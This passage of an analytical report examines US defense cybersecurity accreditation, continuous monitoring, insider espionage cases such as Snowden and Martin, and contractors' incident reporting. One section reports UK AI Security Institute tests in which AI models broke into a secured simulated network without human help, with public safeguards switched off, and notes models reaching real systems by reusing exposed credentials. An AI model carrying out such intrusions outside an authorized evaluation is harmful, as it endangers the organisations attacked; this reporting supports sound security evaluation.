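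After the disclosure, Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for Defense Department systems. It also confirmed to ProPublica that a similar arrangement had operated in GCC. ProPublica reported that in September 2025 the department barred personnel from adversarial countries and required escorts to be technically qualified in the systems they give access to. Cloud providers must also log each escort, each engineer's country of origin and every command they execute. An assessor can check the logs fairly easily, but deciding whether an escort is qualified requires judgment.

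### What became of the Board's recommendations

In 2024, the Board made five recommendations about FedRAMP and the standards behind it. It wanted FedRAMP to re-examine old authorizations periodically, starting with widely used or especially valuable services, and to set up a group of technical advisers. It also wanted security experts from across the government to conduct special reviews in high-impact cases, and these reviews could affect whether a service kept its authorization. The Board recommended that FedRAMP require providers to log access to sensitive data and give customers the logs without extra charge, and that NIST keep updating its controls to match observed attacks. Separately, it asked CISA to check every year which login protections the major providers used and to publish the results.

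These proposals address the failures well. A special review of GCC could have examined the whole login system, including the parts outside the package, and free logs would have given the Commerce Department a chance to find the hackers itself. The proposals would have been less useful against the escort arrangement, which the Board's report does not mention. Sherman and another member, Harry Coker, told ProPublica that they did not recall the Board discussing the arrangement.

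At first the government moved in the Board's direction. In summer 2024 a White House memorandum called on FedRAMP to conduct "rigorous reviews" and to validate providers' complex architectures and encryption. By the time the Board reported, Microsoft had stopped reserving its detailed logs for premium customers. Board member Rob Joyce credited the company with "significant effort" to improve its older systems (*Cyber Safety Review Board*, 2024).

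Then the Trump administration cut FedRAMP's staff and budget and disbanded the Board. By March 2026 FedRAMP had about two dozen employees and a budget of $10 million a year, according to ProPublica, and former staff described it as little more than a rubber stamp. GSA says it has strengthened oversight, but it also told ProPublica that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough". GSA sees FedRAMP's job as making sure agencies have enough information to decide for themselves.

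This division of labor is defensible if agencies have people who can do the work, but ProPublica reports that they often do not. FedRAMP's 2026 rules also make it harder for an agency that finds a gap to demand more from the provider. No special review of GCC or GCC High appears to be public.

FedRAMP will keep existing certifications on the traditional path active until at least the end of 2028, and has told their holders to start planning a move to its new process. For GCC, the move could mean a new examination about 14 years after its first authorization.

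## Periodic authorization and continuous monitoring

The signing key that let Chinese hackers into Microsoft's government email did not exist when FedRAMP authorized the service in 2014. An assessment describes a system at one point in time, and the system changes afterward. The Defense Department and FedRAMP have both been trying to replace or supplement periodic assessments with continuous automated checks.

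### How a system drifts from its assessment

Under the periodic model, assessors examine a system, an official signs an approval, and the process repeats about every three years. CMMC certificates last three years, and the Defense Department has usually reauthorized its own systems about as often. One advantage of this model is that skilled people spend days on one system and can ask questions that automated checks would not cover, such as why an old test application can open the staff's mailboxes. Another is that one official is answerable for the decision.

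However, a first authorization can take 6 to 36 months, and operating costs sometimes exceed $1.5 million per system, according to ATARC's *Continuous Authorization to Operate (cATO) Implementation Playbook* (2025). By the time an official signs the authorization, the oldest evidence may describe machines the owner has already replaced.

Security staff call the growing difference between a system as assessed and as it is now "drift". The hypothetical pump company, which keeps its Navy drawings in an enclave for 40 people, could drift a long way before its certificate expires.

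| Month | What happens | What a weekly automated check would find |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | An assessor confirms all 110 requirements | No problems |
| 4 | An engineer leaves, and nobody closes the account | The account, if the program compares accounts with the staff list |
| 7 | An administrator opens a firewall port so that a vendor can install new design software, and forgets to close it | The open port |
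| 11 | The vendor fixes a serious flaw, but the company never added the program to its patching list | The missing fix, if the inventory includes the program |
| 15 | A new administrator reuses a password that criminals have already stolen from another website | Probably nothing |
| 22 | Hackers use the password and trick the administrator into approving the second login step | Nothing |
| 36 | The assessor returns | |

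If each of the 110 requirements had a 1 percent chance of lapsing in a given year and nobody repaired the lapses, about 33 percent of companies would still meet all of them after one year (0.99¹¹⁰) and fewer than 4 percent after three (0.99³³⁰). In practice, companies repair some lapses, and the yearly affirmation helps if someone checks the requirements before signing it.

A lapse that begins at a random time goes unnoticed, on average, for half the interval between checks. That is 18 months if the only checks are every three years, and three and a half days if they are weekly.

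New flaws have also been arriving faster. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, quotes Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), as saying that Linux developers patched more than a thousand flaws in the core of the widely used operating system in one month. Most would not matter to the pump company, but someone has to identify the ones that do.

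### The Defense Department's continuous authorization

The Department of Defense authorized systems periodically under its Risk Management Framework, the process by which officials choose, assess and approve a system's security controls. The framework also called for monitoring after approval, but in a 2022 memorandum, *Continuous Authorization To Operate (cATO)*, the department's senior information security officer, David McKeown, conceded that in practice it "falls short" at this. The memorandum offered a different status, continuous authorization, to systems whose owners could show that they monitored their controls, could respond to attacks in real or near real time, and built software through an approved and secure process.

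Continuous authorization is mainly for software factories, the teams and tools that write and release military software. These teams may release updates many times a year, and a new review for each one would delay them. Continuous authorization lets them release updates as long as the risk stays within agreed limits. This reduces the disincentive to modernize that the Cyber AB complained of in CMMC.

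DoD's *DevSecOps Continuous Authority to Operate Evaluation Criteria* requires applicants to have an existing authorization with no serious open findings. Their monitoring plan must cover every security control, with automated checks running as often as every hour, minute or second and manual checks perhaps once a year. The authorizing official can see the results on a dashboard in real time. A qualified outside party must conduct a penetration test within 90 days and every year after that.

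The criteria also call for measures of effectiveness and of the harm that security events cause. But each organization chooses its own measures and limits, so an official could not easily use them to compare two software factories.

A continuous authorization has no expiration date, but the department can revoke it if monitoring reveals poor security or after an incident caused by poor practice. The system then returns to its ordinary authorization. This makes revocation easier, since an official can penalize a team without shutting down software that troops are using, but it is also a milder penalty because the poorly defended system can keep running.

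A DoD progress report on software factories calls continuous authorization a significant shift in the department's security practices, but says the department was still collecting data on the factories' costs and productivity. Those data would help show whether the approach saves money, but the department would have to compare intrusions or penetration test results before and after the change to learn whether it makes theft harder.

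### The 2025 replacement for the Risk Management Framework

In September 2025 the Department of War announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, which would replace the old framework on its own networks, as Breaking Defense's *DoD issues replacement for risk management framework* (2025) reported. The department criticized the old framework for relying too much on "static checklists and manual processes". The new one follows a system through design, building, testing, deployment and operation. Automated monitoring starts at deployment, and dashboards and alerts then support the system's defenders.

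The announcement's ten principles include tracking the controls that matter most, reusing assessments across systems and testing defenses against realistic threats. Tracking the most important controls would improve on the scoring method for contractors, which gives little weight to some weaknesses that hackers use. But the announcement does not specify which controls matter most, how often anyone must check them or what result would make a system lose its approval. It promises "near real-time" visibility to unnamed "stakeholders" and reports no results.

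Congress has also pressed for faster approvals. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) reports that the act requires timelines for the officials who authorize cloud systems. The act also bars the department from eliminating certain red teams unless it gives Congress a certification. The two provisions are related because faster approval is less useful if no one tests the system afterwards.

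The new framework does not replace CMMC, but Akin Gump's *The Department of Defense Introduces Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct* (2025) suggests that contractors may one day have to supply live monitoring data. Katie Arrington announced the framework as acting chief information officer. Her successor, Davies, criticized CMMC's point-in-time checks, but contractors still do not have to give the department a continuous view of their networks. A machine shop would struggle to provide one, though an enclave in a cloud service could do it more easily because the provider already collects much of the data.

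### FedRAMP 20x

FedRAMP has gone further in specifying what cloud providers must check. On its traditional path, much of the evidence consists of long documents that people write and other people read. The newer process, 20x, relies on short statements called key security indicators. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) includes indicators that providers review their machines' configurations for drift, automate account management, and secure privileged accounts after suspicious activity.

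Another indicator calls for digital keys to be managed automatically and replaced regularly. Checking it should have exposed Microsoft's 2016 key if the assessment had covered the consumer login system.

The pilot rules in FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment* required providers to check the indicators for their machines at least every seven or every three days, depending on the level, and to check training and other human processes every three months. If a check failed to run, providers had to treat that as a vulnerability too. Assessors examined the checking programs themselves and could not rely on screenshots as evidence of security.

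FedRAMP's June rules (2026) require at least two automated methods for each indicator at Class C (Moderate) and four at Class D (High). Providers must supply 6 months of past results at Class C and 18 months at Class D, although a new service can promise to build up the record. These results and much of the other evidence come in files that an agency's software can read.

Using several monitoring methods protects against a faulty check only if the methods fail independently. If four independent methods each missed 20 percent of problems, together they would miss 0.16 percent (0.2⁴). But if all four relied on the same inventory, they would all miss any server not listed there, every week. An outside assessor therefore still has to look for what the provider has left out.

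Agencies can use the shared data for their own monitoring, and a provider that refuses an agency access must tell FedRAMP within five business days, according to FedRAMP's *20x Class A Related Rules* (2026). This should reduce dependence on a single early review, since any customer could notice when a service begins failing its checks. But agencies need staff to read the data, and ProPublica found that they often lack them.

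The Moderate-level pilot ran from November 2025 to the end of March 2026. FedRAMP (2026) received 14 qualifying submissions, granted the first authorizations on March 6 and approved six more providers by April 27. It concluded that providers could build automated checks into their existing tools and that showing results over time increased users' confidence. It also found that assessors were unsure how deeply to test.

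These results cover speed and practicality, and they come from an agency evaluating its own program. The participants were also unusual, because FedRAMP limited the pilot to companies that had passed an earlier phase, AI services it had prioritized, and a few kinds of compliance tools. Nobody could yet know whether 20x services suffer fewer breaches.

### What automated checks find and miss

Software can find a missing patch or an open port by comparing the system with a rule. This should help against many current attacks. According to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC reports a rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, none of them exploiting new kinds of weakness. How long a gap stays open matters more as attackers become able to search more companies.

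Suppose automated attackers probe a company at random, once every 30 days on average. A company that checks weekly finds a new gap after three and a half days on average. If it closes the gap a week later, there is about a 30 percent chance that an attacker probes while the gap is open. If the gap lasts 18 months, a probe is almost certain. Weekly checks would therefore prevent most of these break-ins, and faster repairs would prevent more.

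Stolen logins are harder to detect because the system's settings have not changed. The account is supposed to exist, it has the right permissions, and the hackers have satisfied the login rules. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that AI models from several companies reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer, mostly by basic means, including reusing exposed credentials. A program can search for publicly leaked passwords, but it will not find one that a spy service has kept secret.

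Defenders can still look for unusual behavior, as the State Department did in 2023, but false alarms limit how well this works. If 500 employees each worked 240 days a year and an alert wrongly flagged 1 percent of those 120,000 working days, analysts would receive 1,200 false alarms a year. If the alert also caught five of the ten days on which an intruder used a stolen account, five of the 1,205 alarms would be real. In an enclave for 40 people, five of 101 alarms would be real, and an analyst could plausibly investigate all of them. The Defense Department's criteria require a response team as well as monitoring, and under the 2022 memorandum, scans and patching alone do not count as active defense.

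Scanners also work from lists of known flaws, so they miss flaws that only attackers know about. In early 2021, a fully patched Exchange server would have passed these checks while hackers were breaking into others like it.

A dishonest employee may not break any technical rule. An engineer who steals drawings needed for the job looks much like one who is working hard. An administrator may also be able to change the checks or delete the results. FedRAMP's indicators include tamper-resistant central logs, which help if the administrator does not control those too. The Defense Department's criteria require teams to track insider threats but largely let the teams choose how.

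### When attackers improve during a certificate's life

A company could avoid drift completely and still become easier to breach because attackers have improved. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, give unusually direct evidence of how fast this can happen. In April 2026, AISI reported that an AI model had for the first time completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that two newer models broke into a much better secured network without human help in every run they completed, while an older model failed every time.

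AISI spent five months building the network with a security company, and the NCSC reviewed the design (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI had not planted a way in. The better model typically needed about 15 hours and $168 of computing, against about 43 hours and $429 for its immediate predecessor. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

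The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI had switched off the safeguards that limit what the public versions will do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also reports that no security team was watching and a setup error gave the model a head start. A company with alert defenders might have stopped the model. The result is therefore weak evidence about the chance of a breach at any particular contractor, but strong evidence that attackers' tools can change greatly in eight months, less than a quarter of a three-year certificate's life.

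An outsider who assumes that a company's breach risk stays constant after certification will underestimate it if attackers' tools improve. Suppose a company has a 5 percent chance of a breach in the first year after certification. If that chance stayed the same, the risk over three years would be about 14 percent. If attackers' tools improved enough to double it every year, to 10 and then 20 percent, the three-year risk would be about 32 percent, even if the company met every requirement throughout.

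Continuous monitoring would not reveal that attackers had become more capable, since every patch would be in place and every setting correct. Testers would have to attack the system again with current tools. The yearly penetration test for continuous authorizations could do this, but a company that passed in March 2026 might not be tested again until March 2027. Officials could order a new test whenever a body such as AISI reports a large jump in attackers' abilities, starting with the companies whose data a foreign state most wants. The CMMC rule requires a new assessment after a significant change to a company's network, but not after a change in what attackers can do.

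## Leaks and espionage by cleared employees

Automated checks often miss dishonest employees, so the government relies heavily on vetting people before giving them access to classified information, and on contractors to watch for warning signs afterwards. Edward Snowden and Harold Martin had both passed that vetting when they took enormous amounts of classified material from the agencies where they worked.

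### How the government vets people

An employer or agency sponsors the applicant, who fills in a long questionnaire about past jobs, debts, foreign contacts, drug use and criminal record. Investigators check the answers against records and interview people who know the applicant. Some agencies also require a polygraph test. Government adjudicators weigh the findings against 13 guidelines, which cover matters such as loyalty to the United States, ties to other countries, finances, personal conduct and the handling of protected information. They consider the whole record, so an old debt or a foreign relative does not automatically disqualify an applicant.

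Investigators used to repeat background checks on cleared employees every five or ten years, depending on the level of access. The Defense Department has moved to continuous vetting, in which computers search criminal, financial and other records and alert officials to anything new. An arrest that could once have gone unnoticed for years may now reach an adjudicator quickly. But these searches would not flag an employee who copies files at work and has no debts or arrests.

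Contractors must report credible information about a cleared employee that falls under any of the 13 guidelines, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2016). The industrial security rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 117.7 Procedures*, also requires each cleared company to run an insider-threat program that will "gather, integrate, and report" signs of a potential or actual threat. DCSA (2016) defines the threat to include people who do harm unwittingly, so the program should catch carelessness as well as spying. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which applies the same rule to its licensees, lists minimum standards that include training cleared staff and monitoring what users do on classified systems.

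Combining information from different departments is probably the most useful part of an insider-threat program. The personnel office may know that an employee has quarreled with a manager, the computer staff may know that the employee is copying a lot of files, and the guards may know that the employee has started coming in at night. Each fact alone has an innocent explanation, so nobody may think to investigate until someone puts the three together.

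The program has two important gaps. First, its monitoring standard covers only classified systems, so a company can comply without monitoring its ordinary network. Second, contractor staff at government sites follow the host agency's procedures under the rule. Their employer may know about their debts and quarrels, but the agency controls the computers they use.

Herbig's 2017 study for the Defense Department, *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947*, describes how the Acme Reporting Company, a cleared firm that transcribed secret congressional testimony in the 1980s, lied to government auditors about its security procedures. Acme gave Randy Jeffries, a messenger with no clearance, the job of tearing up classified pages and putting them in a dumpster in an alley. Jeffries took a pile home and offered it to the Soviets. The auditors revised their audits after the case.

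### Edward Snowden

Much of the public record on Snowden comes from the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016), which is heavily redacted. The committee's staff did not interview Snowden or his coworkers directly, and Snowden and his lawyer said the report was full of falsehoods, according to Morning Consult (2016). The report's dates and its description of his methods come largely from NSA records and forensic work, so they are probably more reliable than its harsh account of his character.

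Snowden received a Top Secret clearance in 2005. Investigators found one person who advised against giving him access, but a counselor recommended him and he passed a polygraph. He then worked for the CIA, where a supervisor recorded six counseling sessions about his behavior between October 2007 and April 2008. In 2009 he applied to an NSA contractor that Dell soon bought. NSA checked the intelligence agencies' shared clearance database on March 31 and found nothing against him. A CIA warning about him entered the database about three weeks later, but the database did not alert NSA. Because of that warning, the CIA refused him access to its information the following year, but in 2012 he moved to a job with NSA in Hawaii.

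Snowden's periodic reinvestigation in 2011 should have caught the problem, but the private company that conducted it for the government reported nothing negative. The company had not tried to confirm his CIA job or speak to his supervisors there, and it obtained character references only from his mother and his girlfriend. Investigators carried out the vetting badly, and agencies did not share what they knew. The committee was unsure whether NSA would have treated him differently if it had seen the warning in 2009.

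Snowden was a systems administrator in Hawaii whose job included moving large numbers of files between servers. On July 12, 2012, about three weeks after a manager reprimanded him for an angry email, he began copying files in bulk. He used two ordinary download tools that NSA kept on its network for administrators. He also searched colleagues' personal drives and persuaded several of them to give him their login credentials. When another administrator asked why he was using so much storage, Snowden gave an explanation that fitted his job. NSA's alerts for unusual traffic did not go off because large transfers were a normal part of his work.

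In March 2013 Snowden moved to the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton as an analyst, which gave him access to more documents. His new desk lacked the computer setup he had been using to take files out, so he drove 20 minutes to his old building after hours. In May he told his supervisor that he needed two weeks off for medical treatment and flew to Hong Kong. Booz Allen began looking for him on June 3 and reported him to NSA on June 5, the day the first article based on his documents appeared.

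Edward Snowden's theft of classified documents went unnoticed for almost 11 months. Officials estimate that he removed about 1.5 million documents from two classified networks. By August 2016 the press had published or cited less than a tenth of one percent of them, and it is unclear who else has seen the rest. Snowden says he acted to inform the public about surveillance. The House Intelligence Committee says that most of the documents had nothing to do with privacy and that he never raised his concerns through official channels.

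The Snowden case is often associated with Booz Allen, but Snowden began copying files while he worked for Dell. An outsider could not have learned much about the risk from either company's accreditation, because NSA ran the networks. The committee concluded that a few fairly simple measures on those networks would have greatly reduced the theft or prevented it: automatically detecting the download tools, disabling USB and disc drives for people who did not need them, and requiring two people to approve any transfer to removable media. The last is similar to the two-person approval that the Defense Department left out of CMMC Level 3.

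### Harold Martin

Snowden's disclosures prompted NSA to tighten its security, but Harold Martin continued to steal classified material for three more years. According to the Justice Department's *Former Government Contractor Sentenced to Nine Years in Federal Prison*, he worked for at least seven companies on assignments at several agencies from 1993 to 2016, and admitted taking classified material from the late 1990s until August 2016. He held clearances up to Top Secret, with access to specially restricted intelligence. Fortune (2016) reports that Booz Allen, his last employer, fired him after his arrest. Booz Allen had also employed Snowden, but this is weak evidence that it was unusually careless, since Martin had been stealing for much of his career and a firm with many cleared employees tends to have more cases.

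When the FBI searched Martin's house and car, it found six boxes of paper and dozens of computers and storage devices. *Government's Response to Defendant's Motion for a Detention Hearing* (2016) puts the digital material at 50 terabytes or more. Investigators had not yet reviewed it all when prosecutors filed the response, so the figure does not show how much was classified. Some documents marked Secret or Top Secret lay openly in his home office, and others were in a car he regularly parked in his driveway. One described a military or intelligence operation that he had no part in.

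Martin had repeatedly signed agreements to protect classified information and had taken many security courses, one of which warned that "it takes just one person to undo it all." Prosecutors acknowledged that he defeated "myriad, expensive controls" but did not explain how. Agreements work only if the people who sign them comply, and software that monitors downloads will not detect printed pages in someone's bag. In a 2007 letter that investigators found among his files, Martin told coworkers they were neglecting the basics of security.

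No insider-threat program seems to have caught Martin. Fortune (2019), citing Politico, reports that he sent cryptic Twitter messages to researchers at Kaspersky Lab, a Russian security company that the US government considered a threat, and that the researchers tipped off NSA. The requirement for contractors to have such programs took effect in May 2016, only three months before his arrest, and DCSA began checking compliance that December, according to DCSA's *Insider Threat*. Reuters' *NSA contractor sentenced to prison for huge theft of classified U.S. data* (2019) reported that officials never found proof that Martin had shared the material. A foreign service could still have taken it from his car.

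### Peter Williams

Peter Williams was general manager of Trenchant, a unit of the defense company L3Harris that develops hacking tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hacking Firm Boss Pleads Guilty to Stealing, Selling Secrets* (2025). In October 2025 he admitted stealing eight exploit components from his employer over three years. Exploits are programs that use software flaws to break into devices. He sold the components to a Russian broker, which Uren (2025) identifies as Operation Zero. The broker publicly offers such tools to customers including the Russian government.

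Trenchant's tools were meant only for the US government and certain allies. The Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* describes written contracts between Williams and the broker that included further payments for technical support after each sale. Prosecutors said the sales were worth up to $4 million in cryptocurrency and could have given Russia access to millions of devices. Williams admitted that his employer lost $35 million. In February 2026, a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison.

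It is less clear which safeguards applied to Williams. He is Australian and had worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency, which would have vetted him, but US prosecutors did not say whether he held an American clearance. They charged him with stealing trade secrets and did not describe the tools as classified. A cleared contractor had to have an insider-threat program throughout the three years of the thefts, but the monitoring standard covered only classified systems. If the tools were on a classified system, the monitoring failed to stop the thefts during that time. A general manager also has good reasons to handle the company's products, and few colleagues are in a position to question it.

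### Benjamin Bishop

Williams acted as a seller, while Benjamin Bishop's case looks more like recruitment by a foreign service, though nobody has proved it. Bishop was a retired Army officer who planned cyber defense as a contractor at the US Pacific Command in Hawaii, with a Top Secret clearance and access to restricted intelligence. Herbig reports that in June 2011 Bishop, then 59, met a 27-year-old Chinese graduate student at a defense conference and began a relationship with her. She asked for help with her research. Bishop took classified documents home to prepare his answers, and told her about nuclear war plans, missile defense and early warning radars.

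Prosecutors did not charge the woman or show that a Chinese agency had sent her, though the press called the case a "honey trap." A foreign service could have got the same information from an agent or from a student who reported what she had learned.

Bishop's clearance required him to report his contacts with foreigners. He reported this one but changed her name to a man's. The rule depended on him to report honestly, and it failed when he had something to hide. The FBI arrested him in March 2013, about 21 months after he met her, and he received 87 months in prison.

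### How rare it is

Herbig used public sources to study 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offenses between 1947 and 2015. These offenses include leaks to the press, illegal exports of military technology, theft of trade secrets for foreign governments and work as an unregistered foreign agent. The FBI stopped some of the 209 before they could pass anything on.

| | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
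|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Government contractors | 12% | 11% | 21% |
| No clearance when they began | 18% | 28% | 43% |
| Volunteered | 51% | 64% | 59% |
| Spied for five years or more | 37% | 26% | 18% |
| Money was a motive | 41% | 45% | 28% |

Contractors' share roughly doubled, but Herbig thinks this is probably because the government hired more contractors after the September 11 attacks. Judging whether contractors are riskier than government employees would also require knowing their share of clearances. The share of people without clearances grew partly because prosecutors made greater use of laws on exports and foreign agents. Some had accomplices with access, and others sold what they remembered or had kept from an old job. Jeffrey Charlton, a Lockheed engineer, took classified documents with him when he retired in 1989 and later tried to sell them for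 $100,000.

Money was still the most common motive after 1990, followed by divided loyalties at 22 percent. Resentment and the wish to please someone were also common. But 68 percent of the 67 people in this group received no payment, so a search for unexplained wealth would miss most of them. Foreign intelligence services recruited only 16 of the 67. Most of the others volunteered or were brought in by friends and family.

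Of the 67, 37 held a clearance when they began, about 1.4 a year over 26 years. Millions of Americans hold clearances. If the number was 4 million throughout, a round figure for illustration, about one holder in 2.8 million began spying or leaking each year and was later found out.

The worst cases cost far more than the average. The House committee wrote that the government had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the damage Snowden caused and would eventually spend billions. If one case in 20 cost $2 billion and each of the others cost $35 million, the loss in the Williams case, the average would be about $133 million. At 1.4 cases a year, the annual cost would be about $190 million, or $47 for each clearance holder, and three quarters of it would come from the one case in 20. These estimates don't include the danger to American troops, which the committee also feared.

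### Why nobody knows the true rate

Herbig acknowledges that there are undoubtedly more cases that have not been discovered or made public. Some of the known ones took decades to emerge. In 1983, Cuba recruited Marta Velazquez, who became a lawyer at several US agencies. The FBI learned of her only in 2002, from Ana Montes, a spy she had recruited, and the public learned of her in 2013. Martin's own messages to strangers exposed him, and Snowden identified himself. If such accidents account for many discoveries, the number of known cases is a poor guide to the number of spies.

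Herbig calls the fall in long spying careers, from 37 percent to 18 percent, heartening, but it may also be partly an illusion. Someone who began spying in 2011 could not have completed five years by 2015. The study omitted anyone still undetected, and a spy who began in 1975 had 40 years to be discovered, far longer than a recent one.

At the rate of known cases, a company that employs 10,000 cleared people for ten years has about a 3.5 percent chance of having at least one spy or leaker. If nine in ten spies and leakers go undetected, the chance is about 30 percent. Nowrasteh (2021), in *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration*, argues that the government should counter espionage in ways whose benefits exceed their costs. That is a sensible test, but the calculation can change by a factor of ten depending on how many undiscovered spies one assumes there are.

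### What vetting can achieve

Vetting probably keeps out some people with obvious problems, such as serious debts or hidden ties to a foreign government, and discourages others from applying. Nobody can count how many of them would have become spies. The low rate of espionage among clearance holders is consistent with good vetting, but it would also be low if almost nobody wanted to spy.

Vetting has had mixed results in individual cases. CIA officer Jim Nicholson began selling secrets to Russia in 1994. He failed a routine polygraph the following year, which led to an investigation and his arrest in 1996. But Cuban intelligence gave Ana Montes practice polygraphs, and she spied for 17 years, becoming the Defense Intelligence Agency's top analyst on Cuba. Cuba had also already recruited Kendall Myers when it told him to find a job with access to secrets. Vetting did not exclude him, and he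 became a State Department analyst with a Top Secret clearance.

Future spies are hard to identify partly because they are so rare. At the known rate, about 10 in a million clearance holders would spy at some point in a 28-year career. A very good check that flagged 8 of those 10 and only 1 percent of everyone else would also flag about 10,000 honest people. An agency might accept that many errors when screening applicants, but it could hardly dismiss 10,000 experienced employees to remove 8 spies. Real checks are probably much less accurate. Quarrels with managers and chronic lateness stand out in Snowden's file, but many loyal employees also quarrel with managers or are often late.

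Vetting also cannot predict how people will change. Bishop was 59 and near the end of a long career when he met the student. Continuous vetting and insider-threat programs can detect such changes better than a single investigation, but they work only if someone reports the warning signs and someone else acts on them.

Limiting what each person can take may therefore reduce losses more than better vetting would. In the example above, vetting that halved the number of cases would halve the total cost. Controls that capped the worst cases at $100 million each, without preventing any, would cut the total by about 71 percent. Two-person approval and disabled USB ports limit losses in this way, and they work without anyone identifying the spy in advance.

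Agencies can be slow to adopt these controls even when the need is clear. The House committee found that in July 2014, a year after Snowden's disclosures, NSA had not finished putting some relatively simple ones in place, including two-stage controls for systems administrators. In August 2016, the month the FBI arrested Martin, the Defense Department's Inspector General reported that NSA had still not effectively reduced the number of people with special access to its networks.

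## Whether accredited contractors suffer fewer intrusions

Snowden and Martin worked for cleared companies, Boeing held a facility clearance, and Microsoft's government email service had a FedRAMP authorization. A list of accredited victims like these can't show whether accreditation helps, because it leaves out accredited companies that avoided intrusions and unaccredited companies that suffered them. It does show which systems the thieves entered and who noticed the thefts.

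| Case | Accreditation held | What the thief got into | Did the accreditation cover it? | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing, 2010 | Facility clearance | Unclassified company network | No | Apparently the government |
| Lockheed Martin, 2011 | Facility clearance | Unclassified network, with a partner's login | No | Lockheed's analysts |
| Newport submarine contractor, 2018 | Not public; probably a clearance | Unclassified network | Not the clearance; the DFARS clause probably applied | Not public |
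| Contractors that Russian hackers targeted, 2020–2022 | Facility clearances | Email and Microsoft 365 | No | Not public |
| Unnamed defense organization, 2021 | Not public | Email server and shared drives | Not public | CISA and an outside firm |
| Microsoft's government email, 2023 | FedRAMP Moderate | Exchange Online | Yes, but probably not the stolen key | The State Department |
| Microsoft's corporate email, 2023–2024 | FedRAMP, for its government services | Old test environment, then staff email | No | Microsoft |
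| Edward Snowden, 2012–2013 | His own clearance and his employers' | NSA's classified networks | Not the employers'; NSA ran the networks | Snowden, by going public |
| Harold Martin, until 2016 | His own clearance and his employers' | Classified material at several agencies | Not the employers'; the agencies held the material | Kaspersky researchers |

Of the nine cases, only the theft of government email from Microsoft is publicly known to have involved a breach of a system that an independent assessor had examined. None of them involved a break-in to a contractor's classified network. This is modest evidence that the rules for classified systems work, though the government would have good reason to keep such a break-in secret.

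The victim's own staff caught the intruder in only two of the nine cases. If victims depend this much on others to tell them, they probably miss many intrusions, so the number of known breaches depends on how well companies detect intruders as well as how well they defend themselves.

### Twenty intrusions, two of them known

Transportation Command moves troops and equipment, and private airlines supply more than 90 percent of the military's capacity to carry passengers. The Senate Armed Services Committee's 2014 *Inquiry into Cyber Intrusions Affecting U.S. Transportation Command Contractors* found that advanced persistent threat groups, all linked to China, broke into the networks of the command's contractors at least 20 times between June 2012 and May 2013. The command knew of two of these intrusions.

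The command had included a reporting clause in its contracts since 2010. More than 80 companies were subject to it, but by August 2013 the command had received only two reports. The two companies that reported told the committee that their contracts had not required them to.

The committee then asked 11 contractors about intrusions during roughly the first half of 2013. Eight knew of none. The other three listed 32, including one from that August. Advanced persistent threat groups carried out 11 of these, and the command knew of one.

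The 11 contractors were six airlines, three shipping companies and two information technology firms. Both technology firms had found intrusions, 28 in all, while only one of the nine transport companies had found any. Hackers may target technology firms more often, but those firms are also better at detecting intrusions. The committee noted that the eight companies that found no intrusions may have had some without knowing it.

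The command did not receive the reports for ordinary reasons. The reporting clause was only an option in the contract of the firm with 24 intrusions, and the command had not exercised it. The other technology firm thought the clause applied only to a single network that a subcontractor ran. None of the contractors who discussed the clause with the committee understood it as the command had intended. The FBI knew of 15 intrusions and other incidents involving these state-linked groups, but it needed to know which companies mattered to the command. The command did not send it a list until January 2014, when the inquiry was nearly over.

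Even a contractor that understood the clause had to report only intrusions into networks that held defense information. The committee examined the airlines that had pledged long-range passenger aircraft for emergencies. Those that did almost no military flying in 2011 accounted for more than 57 percent of the pledged total, measured by the points the command used to value the aircraft. In a war the military would depend on these airlines' ordinary commercial networks, yet a Chinese intrusion into one of those networks did not have to be reported if the network held no defense information. Like accreditation, which covers only the systems inside its boundary, the reporting rule left out other networks, so a count of mandatory reports misses intrusions into them.

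In July 2015 Transportation Command's leaders told the committee that they had made progress, according to FCW's *Transportation Command upbeat in cyber progress report* (2015). The inquiry took place before the 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171 existed, so it provides no evidence about whether they work. It does indicate that the Defense Department could not have determined at the time whether accredited contractors suffered fewer intrusions, because the office that relied on these companies did not know when hackers broke into them.

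### What contractors report now

Defense contractors now send their incident reports to the Defense Department's Cyber Crime Center (DC3). GAO's *DOD Cybersecurity* (2022) found that DC3 received more than 1,500 mandatory reports between September 2015 and the end of 2021, as well as 4,371 voluntary ones.

GAO examined a sample of the mandatory reports and estimated that 36 percent described a successful break-in and 9 percent a failed attempt. In the other 55 percent, the company listed the outcome as unknown, so the 1,500 reports could include between about 540 and 1,370 successful break-ins. In about a fifth of the reports, the company did not know whether the intruders had affected protected information, and only about 11 percent had a follow-up.

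The clause gives companies 72 hours to report an incident after discovering it, but about half of the reports arrived after more than four days, and a fifth after more than 20. DC3 officials told GAO that they cannot enforce the deadline and that enforcement is up to the contracting officer. Late reports could delay a warning to other companies, but they have little effect on the accuracy of a yearly count.

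Missing reports are a bigger problem for counting intrusions. DC3 officials said several contractors found the malicious SolarWinds software on their systems but did not report it because they had not seen it run or take data. The department's network defenders, who monitor contractors' connections to the military network, also recorded incidents in a separate database, and DC3 officials did not know those incidents were there.

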